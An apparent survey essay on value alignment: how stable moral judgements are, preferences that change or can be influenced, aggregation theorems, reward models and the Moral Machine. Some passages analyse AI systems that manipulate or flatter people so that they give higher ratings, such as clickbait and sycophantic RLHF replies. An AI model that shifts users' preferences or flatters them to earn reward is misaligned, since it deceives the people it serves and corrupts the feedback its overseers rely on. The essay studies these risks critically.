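If a person's values are changing, their choices in the first session should resemble those in the second more than those in the fifth, whereas random slips should leave the resemblance equal. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a follow-up with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models' predictions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation between agreement and gap was only −0.12. Participants' choices drifted somewhat over the two weeks, but noise accounted for much more of the variation.

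The average combines participants whose answers changed in different ways. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their fitted models. The 153 people in the less stable half on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic, and models trained on one of their sessions usually predicted their choices less well as time went on. The 196 people with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer characteristics in later sessions. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered most to them.

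An agent should ignore choices that people make because they are tired and follow choices that reflect a view they have worked out, but the two kinds of choices look the same. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. This would help, although Dietrich and List warn that the reasons people state are not always their real ones.

People's responses to kidney choices and dilemmas are judgements about cases, so they test values only indirectly. General moral statements are closer to values, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give some figures for comparison. In their own study, ratings of cases made a week apart had a correlation of 0.66. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how far people endorse general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, one team reported correlations from 0.68 to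 0.82 and another from 0.46 to 0.75. This rough comparison gives little support to the idea that general values are much steadier than judgements about cases. If anything, it favours the questionnaire, because combining several answers on each topic cancels out some of the noise.

### Wording and order

In the best-known experiment on wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They told one group that programme A would save 200 people, while B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. They told another group that 400 people would die under programme C, while D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, but 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second chose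 C.

Most effects of this kind are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which researchers described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. When each wording went to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced this to 0.22 standard deviations. If half of people approve of an action under one wording, an effect of that size means that roughly 59% would approve under the other.

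The philosopher Joshua May argues that effects of this size leave most moral beliefs untouched. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reply in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that such effects would cause trouble even if May's estimates were right. A comparison between groups can also understate the number of people affected. If one wording wins over 15% of people and puts off another 6%, the groups differ by only nine percentage points, although the wording changes the answers of 21%.

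Expertise does not seem to protect people's moral judgements from the effects of wording and order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that these effects were at least as large in professional philosophers as in other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested values more directly in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found that the order in which philosophers read a set of cases substantially affected which general moral principles they later endorsed. A developer who asked these philosophers for their principles, to avoid the noise in their judgements, would therefore still have collected some of it.

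One explanation is that people construct their preferences when asked for them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, which holds that people often do this from the wording, the available comparisons and other cues, instead of consulting a stored ranking. People may express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. On this view, a thumbs-up button and a comparison of two replies each influence the preference they record, so they differ in more than precision.

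The theory that people construct their preferences is compatible with stable values, because people have to construct them from something, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that they do so partly from values. But the result on philosophers' principles suggests that people also construct some of their answers about values when asked.

### Change over years

Over longer periods, people's relative positions on a value can stay stable while the group's average changes, or the reverse. Suppose researchers ask the same people at age 20 and again at 50 how important security is to them. Their relative positions are stable if those who cared most at 20 still care most at 50, and the average is stable if the group as a whole cares as much as before. A correlation between the two sets of answers measures only relative positions, so it would be 1 even if everyone's rating had risen by two points.

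An agent that serves one person needs to know whether that person's own priorities have changed. Suppose a woman rates freedom 5 and security 4 at age 20. By the time she is 50, everyone's rating for security has risen by two points and nobody's rating for freedom has changed. Everyone ranks the same relative to other people on both values, but she now puts security first. An assistant that still used her old ratings could give her the wrong advice about emigrating.

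Kanwal and Tran describe four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as those in Schwartz's theory. They consider the abstract values relatively persistent. Much of the evidence they cite for long-term change concerns averages. Large international surveys find that generations differ in their values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's average shifts as younger generations replace older ones. The average could shift in this way even if no individual's values changed.

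There is also evidence that people's values change during their lives. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, while older people increasingly favour close relationships and emotional meaning. Studies that follow the same people through adulthood find that their personality traits shift on average towards greater self-control. Personality traits are not values, though, and an average shift could come from everyone changing a little or from a few people changing a lot.

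### When the agent can change the person

The agent may also cause changes in people's values, as well as having to keep up with changes that happen anyway. Suppose a driver gives her town's current traffic policy, A, a rating of 5 for each year she lives under it, and gives a proposed ban on cars in the centre, B, a 3. But after a year of quiet streets under B, she would rate it 9. An agent that plans the town's transport has to decide which of her ratings to use.

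*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such cases as dynamic reward Markov decision processes. These have states, actions and transitions, like the models used in ordinary reinforcement learning, but add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world.

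Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the agent should maximise. The table applies them to the driver over ten years, assuming that if the agent does nothing, the town keeps A and her ratings stay the same.

| Standard | Whose ratings count | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Her present self, for all ten years | 50 | 30 | A |
| Real-time reward | Her self in each year, for that year | 50 | 84 | B |
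| Final reward | Her self at the end, looking back | 50 | 90 | B |
| Natural shifts reward | The self she would have been without the agent | 50 | 30 | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her self in each year, if the agent leaves her preferences as they would have been | 50 | Ruled out | A |
| Myopic reward | Her present self, for the next year only | 5 | 3 | A |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks as correct | Depends | Depends | Depends |
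| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, each with a veto on anything worse than doing nothing | Allowed | Ruled out | A |

The numbers would be the same if B were a ban on foreign news, which she came to rate at 9 because she no longer heard anything against it. Most people would probably give the later rating more weight in the case of the car ban. Carroll and colleagues also argue, with their own examples, that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make influence that seemed objectionable seem desirable, so we cannot always determine the correct standard from the model.

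Using the driver's present ratings protects her from manipulation, but it also prevents her from discovering that she likes quiet streets. If she already lived under the news ban and approved of it, the same standard would require the agent to keep it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The standard can also lead an agent to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but by his original standard the assistant should keep him a poet.

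Using future ratings rewards the agent for making people easier to satisfy. The real-time standard can do the same, depending on how far ahead the agent plans. On the driver's ratings, A scores higher over one year, by 5 to 3, but B scores higher over two years, by 12 to 10. Planning only a short way ahead isn't a reliable safeguard, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's engagement today and damages their trust later, so only an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it.

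Carroll and colleagues find that existing systems come close to applying several of these standards. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to the real-time standard. RLHF for language models is closer to the final standard, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments likewise rated sycophantic replies after reading them.

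Adding up ratings from different selves also assumes that those selves use the same scale. Suppose quiet streets made the driver more cheerful about everything, so that she would then rate A at 10 and B at 9. Both selves prefer A, but ten years of B still scores higher by the real-time standard, 84 to 50. To interpret the 9, the agent has to know how the changed driver would rate A.

Following a reflective self, one that has thought carefully and knows the facts, is a privileged reward in the table. Carroll and colleagues object that someone has to make a moral choice about which self to privilege, even if this one may seem a fairer judge than either of the others. Harsanyi's true preferences raise the same difficulty. Reflection can also change people. A driver who spends a year in a car-free town and one who reads reports about it may both end up well informed but with different preferences,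 and the idea of reflection doesn't settle which of them to follow.

People sometimes try to decide in advance which of their preferences should count. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore this and order her some. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent meta-preferences like the one behind her first request only indirectly, because its reward functions don't evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

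### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran make meta-preferences central. They treat alignment as a problem of controlling how an AI system affects people's preferences over time. The system still tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not create too much conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values.
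- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not be too dissatisfied with the course of events when looking back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** The system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences.
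- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints can separate cases that look identical in Carroll and colleagues' model, which combines beliefs and preferences in θ, whereas Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately. A ban on foreign news would probably leave the driver with more false beliefs, so epistemic integrity would rule it out. The same constraint would allow a car ban that the town described honestly. Empowerment would favour trying the car ban for six months before making it permanent.

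The other constraints are less secure. The formula for reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so a system that manipulated someone into approving of the result would satisfy it. Bounded influence has to prevent this, and its formula doesn't do quite what Kanwal and Tran intend:

gap at time t = distance between the person's expected preferences at t under the system and under the baseline

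One limit applies to the sum of these gaps and another to each gap. The limit on each gap restricts the total distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. If the limit were two points, the driver's rating could rise two points overnight but could never rise three, however slowly. The sum counts a lasting change again in every period, so a teacher who gave a pupil a lifelong love of music could add more to it than a manipulator whose influence soon wore off.

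These formulas can be fixed, but choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be a suitable baseline in education, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and all the limits for others to choose, and say that these choices involve moral commitments. Their framework makes clear which decisions a designer has to make about influence.

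### The objection to any fixed specification

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed description of values, whether a reward model, a utility function or a list of written principles, can keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned. It gives three reasons. First, facts about what people choose do not establish what anyone ought to do. Second, values are plural and often have no common scale. Third, a capable system changes the world in ways that alter what the words in its specification mean.

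The third reason adds most to the problem of change. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to get users' consent before it takes important actions, where "consent" means explicit approval. As the assistant becomes part of their daily lives, users start to approve things because they have grown attached to it. Their explicit approval used to be freely given, but now it may not be. More data on which actions users approve would not reveal this, because explicit approval would still be recorded as consent. The two financial advisers posed a similar problem, but here the system's own success is what separates explicit approval from free approval.

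Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops responding to the process it governs. Retraining a reward model every month only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. He grants that continual updating is partly the right answer, but he wants systems that can also revise the concepts they use to interpret values, by constantly interacting with people who are themselves reasoning about morality. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

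Spizzirri argues that meta-preferences do not solve the problem of changing values. A designer could fix only these rules for resolving conflicts and let everything else change, but the rules are also values that people disagree about. Settling that disagreement takes further rules, so the designer must either stop at an arbitrary point or keep adding rules forever.

The best answer to this is that a fixed procedure can have changing content. A country's constitution can stay the same while its legislature changes almost every ordinary law. A rule such as "follow what this user would endorse after a trial period and an honest account of the alternatives" would likewise give different instructions as the user changed. The choice of rule still needs a moral defence, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Spizzirri objects that people disagree about which procedure is right and that a procedure's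 concepts can become outdated. These are good reasons to allow amendments to the procedure, but they don't show that systems should have no fixed specification at all.

His alternative also needs a standard of this kind. He says that an open system should resist manipulation and develop in response to moral considerations instead of drifting towards whatever serves its other goals. Telling moral development from drift requires a view of the difference that stays fixed long enough to be applied. The evidence on repeated questions makes such a standard more important. If 14% of people's verdicts on a dilemma reverse within a week, mostly for no reason they can report, a system that responded to every change would often be following noise.

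Spizzirri acknowledges that an open system's values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to detect. He thinks people could manage this risk by watching the system develop, as psychologists watch children. But he concedes that the monitoring scheme would itself be a specification, which could also stop changing, and he leaves that problem unsolved.

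## Combining the values of many people

Most of the examples so far concern an agent that serves one person. A school's tutoring assistant or a driverless car has to act for many people at once, and it can take only one action even when they disagree. Its designers need a rule that turns many people's rankings or scores into one decision. If they don't choose one, their training method still applies a rule, because it has to combine the conflicting answers.

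### A voting cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a boy tells his school's tutoring assistant that he cheated in a test. The assistant can tell his teacher, tell his parents or keep it private. The school asks a teacher, a parent and a pupil to rank the options.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Tell the teacher | Tell the parents | Keep it private |
| Parent | Tell the parents | Keep it private | Tell the teacher |
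| Pupil | Keep it private | Tell the teacher | Tell the parents |

A two-to-one majority prefers telling the teacher to telling the parents, telling the parents to keeping the matter private, and keeping the matter private to telling the teacher. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the school holds a vote between two of the options and then another between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

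In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, and a rule turns their rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. The rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
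- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. It gives an option one point for every option ranked below it in each person's ranking. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two equal groups of voters. One group ranks five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other ranks them y, w, x, u, v, so x beats y by 6 to 5. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

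### What scores add

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose the three people at the school also score each option out of ten.

| | Tell the teacher | Tell the parents | Keep it private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Parent | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Pupil | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 13 |

Telling the parents now wins. But if the scores are ordinary utilities, the pupil's numbers could all be doubled and still represent the same preferences, including his preferences among gambles. The totals would then be 22, 18 and 23, and keeping it private would win. Adding scores makes sense only if a point means the same for everyone. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for numerical utilities if each person's scale can change independently.

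Different rules need different comparisons. To add scores, the school has to compare gains and losses, such as whether the pupil gains more from privacy than the teacher loses. To choose the option that is best for whoever does worst, it has to compare how well off people are, but not the size of their gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such comparisons are sometimes possible. For example, if one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the wish to avoid illness should clearly count for more than the wish to avoid inconvenience. But they argue that each comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't supply.

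### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual technical argument for adding up utilities in AI alignment is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, that the agent's do too, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. It also assumes that if everyone ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the agent. It follows that the agent's utility function is, apart from a possible constant, a weighted sum of everyone else's:

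U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The proof has two main steps. First, the agent must be indifferent between any two gambles that have the same expected utility for every person, so the agent's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. Second, a coin toss between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and for the agent, so the agent's utility must increase linearly with each person's. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it applies to one group of people with fixed preferences, not to a rule that has to work for every possible group.

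The main objection is that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling the pupil's scores while halving his weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until people's utilities are on a common scale. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who is equally likely to be any of the people affected. But that decision-maker would still have to compare being the exposed pupil with being the parent who wasn't told, which requires the same common scale.

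The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the agent should follow expected utility theory. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. If the agent ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, tossing a coin is only as good as giving the kidney to the first patient, although many people think the toss is fairer. A defender of the theory can treat receiving the kidney "after a fair toss" as a different outcome, but then has to say when outcomes may be redescribed in this way.

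### The same problem with values

A designer who models people's values has to combine scores across values as well as across people. The model of Sierra and colleagues gives a change a score from −1 to 1 for each person and each value. The designer can combine each person's scores into one and then combine the results across people, or combine everyone's scores on each value and then combine the results across values.

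Suppose a block of flats might replace its porter with a camera. One resident thinks the camera would improve security but be intrusive. Another thinks the porter is better at stopping burglars but dislikes him watching her visitors.

| | Security | Privacy | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second resident | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

The camera scores −0.5 if the designer takes each resident's worst score and then averages across residents, but 0.25 if the designer averages the residents' scores on each value and then takes the lowest average. Whether the porter keeps his job therefore depends on the order in which the designer combines the scores.

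Sierra and colleagues note that averaging at both steps gives the same result in either order, which here is 0.25. Taking the worst score at both steps also gives the same result in either order, here −0.5. The order matters when a designer mixes the two rules. A designer may have good reason to mix them, for example to allow trade-offs between people without letting one person's gain in security hide that same person's loss of privacy.

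Averaging can also discard how much each person cares about each value. Suppose the first resident gives privacy 90% of the weight and the second gives security 90%. Each then gives the camera an overall score of −0.35, so both oppose it. An agent that stored only the average score on each value would record 0.25 for both values and install the camera anyway.

### What a single reward model hides

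Reward models usually merge people's answers without anyone stating a rule for combining them. If reply A beats reply B in 73% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model scores A one point higher. At least three different groups of annotators could produce that 73%.

| Group | How its members choose |
|---|---|
| Mild shared leaning | Everyone picks A 73% of the time |
| Sharp split | 73% always pick A and 27% always pick B |
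| Many without a preference | 46% always pick A and 54% pick at random |

Asking the same people again would help to tell these groups apart, but a set of single, anonymous answers isn't enough. A pooled reward model can't distinguish an even split from shared indifference, because neither produces a gap in scores. It can distinguish an even split from full agreement, because unanimous choices produce a large gap. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that it can't, which is too strong if taken literally.

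Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave an early general account of the problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is answering. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on ratings from its customers, who mostly come from wealthier families. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income US students, so the assistant learns to mention them less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the assistant mentions the grants and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning them gives an average gain of 3.2 points, but answers that do so lose 80% of comparisons.

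Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks replies by Borda count, which here means a reply's average chance of being preferred to another. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any reply any score. The model therefore shares Borda count's weaknesses. Its ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies are in the dataset, and annotators can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

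The ranking matches average utility if hidden context affects every reply in the same way, like random noise. It can differ greatly from average utility when some replies divide people more than others. In one simulated example, people agree about most options, but a fifth of the options are worth a great deal to half the people and nothing to the rest. Borda count ranks a divisive option with an average utility of 0.9 level with an uncontroversial one worth 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

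One proposed reward model gives each reply a range of scores, so that developers can see where people may disagree. It was tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The model could therefore detect a conflict without knowing which instructions each annotator had followed.

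### Later work on disagreement among raters

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts a spread of scores. It uses four datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison, which gives the model direct evidence of disagreement. Ignoring disagreement can also make a reward model worse at scoring responses. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

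*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a training method can lose. It describes a standard reward model as a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's answers. In the paper, utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose the option they value more. If each person gives one comparison and β is 10, every method has some population for which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average utility. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the limit for any method, and it can worsen exponentially with β when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as developers usually do.

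An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee for large β. Without the constraint to stay close to the starting model, it chooses a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. At the school, it would choose each of the three options a third of the time. These results are for worst cases and don't show how much real systems lose. The calculation also relies on people's utilities sharing a scale.

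Some disagreement arises only because annotators have to choose one reply. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three replies to each of 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, more than one reply was acceptable to at least two of the three people, so picking a single winner would discard a reply that a majority accepted. One of its examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it formed Malaysia with other territories.

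The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it may appear. Participants accepted 65% of replies overall, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. The result does show that forced choices can make acceptable replies look like failures. A reward model can avoid this by giving several replies equally high scores, provided its training data mark them as equally acceptable.

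### The Moral Machine

Some researchers have combined people's moral judgements deliberately. From June 2016, visitors to the Moral Machine website judged what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when it could save only one of two groups. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas came in sessions of 13 and varied nine factors: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status; whether they were passengers or pedestrians; whether pedestrians were crossing legally; and whether the car had to swerve.

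Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They spared young characters about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. The preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster with Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one with Latin America.

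The participants chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. In the dilemmas, participants also knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car would have to estimate what was in front of it and how badly a collision would hurt people.

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that could make these decisions. It has four steps:

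1. **Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes, each described by 23 features, such as the number of children and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.
2. **Learn.** A program fits a separate model to each person, with a weight for each feature.
3. **Summarise.** The program averages everyone's weights to produce a single model.
4. **Decide.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and chooses the highest.

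The system is meant only for emergencies in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do. It averages the models in advance because a car would not have time to consult more than a million of them.

In 3,000 test cases, the average model chose the same outcome as a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This shows that the average model can stand in for the individual models, but not that those models are accurate. Visitors made only about 14 comparisons each on average. In simulations with five options, models fitted to 30 comparisons per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. The method may suit smaller, better-informed groups. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project in which a few dozen people involved in a food charity judged where donations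 should go. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted about 90% of choices.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once they have a single averaged model, a wide range of voting rules pick the same winner. This avoids Arrow's problem only because the averaging has already resolved the disagreement. The averaged model describes an imaginary population whose members differ only by random noise, so their preferences can't form a majority cycle.

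The averaging can also give some people more influence than others. The program infers preferences from consistency, so it gives larger weights to someone who always applies the same rule than to someone who hesitates. A person who always spares pedestrians may therefore count for more than one who agonises over the choice, even if the first person doesn't care more.

### Minorities and shared prejudice

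Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how this averaging affects a minority. They imagine two groups, each with no internal disagreement, and show that the smaller group wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and that its share shrinks as the groups disagree more. By their formula, a group with 30% of the population wins about 26% of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, but only about 13% if they agree on a sixth. The minority would do even worse under simple majority voting, where it would win no disputes.

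If people misreport their preferences to influence the result, the majority can exaggerate its views enough to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Following one randomly chosen person's preferences would give the minority influence in proportion to its size and remove any reason to lie. But this method ignores everyone else's preferences, and critics think it leaves too much to chance.

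Giving minorities their share doesn't help if most people in every group have the same prejudice. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in the average, which is reasonable for mistakes that differ from person to person but not for mistakes that most people share. Awad and colleagues found that participants from countries with greater economic inequality treated characters of high and low social status more unequally. A self-driving car that used these participants' average preferences would repeat that unequal treatment when deciding whom to save.

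*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that designers would be building such bias into vehicles. Leaving race and ethnicity out of the data would be the designers' own ethical choice, and the result would no longer accurately reflect the culture. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using features such as gender and profession is contentious. They want designers to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the votes only where those principles don't settle the case. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that, according to Awad, the original experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences. Even if a survey describes a prejudice accurately, that isn't a reason to automate it.

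Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the same objection to language models. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic or sexually demeaning content, a model trained on their pooled answers is likely to produce it. Developers could give more weight to the answers of people harmed by such content, who may also know more about its effects. But in choosing the weights, the developers would be making a moral judgement before counting any answers.

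### Agreeing on norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers align each AI system with norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. A driverless car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should respect its user's values, admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others.

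They argue that RLHF often works this way already, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally want it. Their answers are then evidence about a standard that the system is meant to meet.

This proposal is broadly contractualist, meaning it bases norms on what people could agree to. In Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Other versions require only that everyone benefits compared with a fair starting point.

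Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people will find it much easier to agree on general requirements than on a ranking of every possible outcome. People with different aims could also use different systems within shared limits. A single system that served humanity's combined preferences would need to process an enormous amount of information, and whoever controlled it would have great power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial.

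Negotiation can produce options that a vote would leave out. The teacher, parent and pupil might all accept, each for a different reason, an assistant that keeps confessions about homework private but reports cheating in exams, and warns pupils of this in advance. This was not one of the three original options.

### Whether agreement avoids aggregation

If they can't find such a compromise, requiring agreement doesn't settle what the assistant should do. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions, but it can leave options unranked. At the school, it ranks none of the original three, because people disagree about every pair. The result then depends on what the assistant does by default. If it keeps secrets until everyone agrees otherwise, the pupil can get his way by refusing every proposal, and the teacher can do the same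 if the default is to tell the teacher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that disagreement matters less when a system barely affects outsiders, because each person can use their own system. This is a good answer for many personal assistants, but not for a self-driving car, which affects other people on the road. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But to predict what people would agree to, a designer has to model what each person wants and how much each would concede, and the model has to include some way of balancing their claims.

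Scanlon's test also compares burdens on different people. Whether someone can reasonably reject a rule on wearing masks depends on how the burden of a mask compares with the burden of illness. In its usual form, the test compares individual objections one at a time, so mild discomfort for a million people can't outweigh severe illness for one. This combines people's claims without adding up their burdens, and is more like taking the worst score than averaging.

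So agreement mostly shifts the problem of aggregation to deciding who negotiates, what happens if they fail and which objections count as reasonable. That can still be an improvement, because people can argue about a written norm more easily than about the weights in a reward model. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that driverless cars should not choose between victims by age or other personal features. This rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young that Awad and colleagues found. They warn that policymakers who adopt such a rule will have to explain it and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

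## Building agents from explicit models of values

The German rule puts a value into a machine without asking anyone to rank victims. Some researchers try to do this more generally by giving an agent an explicit model of the values behind people's preferences. They may tie each value to properties that a program can check, learn a separate score for each value, interview people about what they pay attention to when they choose, or write down principles with the reasons for them. They hope such an agent will handle situations that people's comparisons don't cover better than a reward model would. But each method reintroduces at least one assumption of preference models.

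### Values tied to checkable properties

Sierra and colleagues scored values by the properties of a state, but left the modeller to find those properties. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, take up this problem with uHelp, a phone app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as covering a shift or borrowing chairs for a party. When the developers discussed the app with an association of single parents in Barcelona, the parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. The developers later considered a community of volunteers who support older people. Requiring give and take would have shut out the older people, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

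A value taxonomy can hold both meanings. It is a diagram with an abstract value at the top, more specific concepts below it, and checkable properties at the bottom. Each item has an importance, which in this example is a number from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important). To adapt the app to a new community, the developers change the importances and add a branch if the existing ones don't cover what its members mean. Osman and d'Inverno give these illustrative figures for fairness:

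| Property | Single parents | Community supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in proportion to offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Requests in proportion to times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks spread evenly among volunteers | 0.7 | 0.9 |

People rarely want to rate every item, so a program fills the gaps by setting the importance of each concept to the average of the items directly below it. This can give odd results. If the volunteers rate an even division of work at 0.9 and give-and-take at 0, fairness averages 0.45, as though rejecting one meaning of fairness made them care half as much about fairness itself. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, fairness instead gets 0.9, the value of the only branch rated above 0.

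The agent then calculates how well some behaviour matches the value:

alignment = sum of (importance × degree satisfied) ÷ number of properties

Suppose a community satisfies proportionate requests to degree 0.5 and even division to degree 0.9, and these properties have importances of 1 and 0.5. Its alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2, or 0.475. The figure means little by itself, because a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75.

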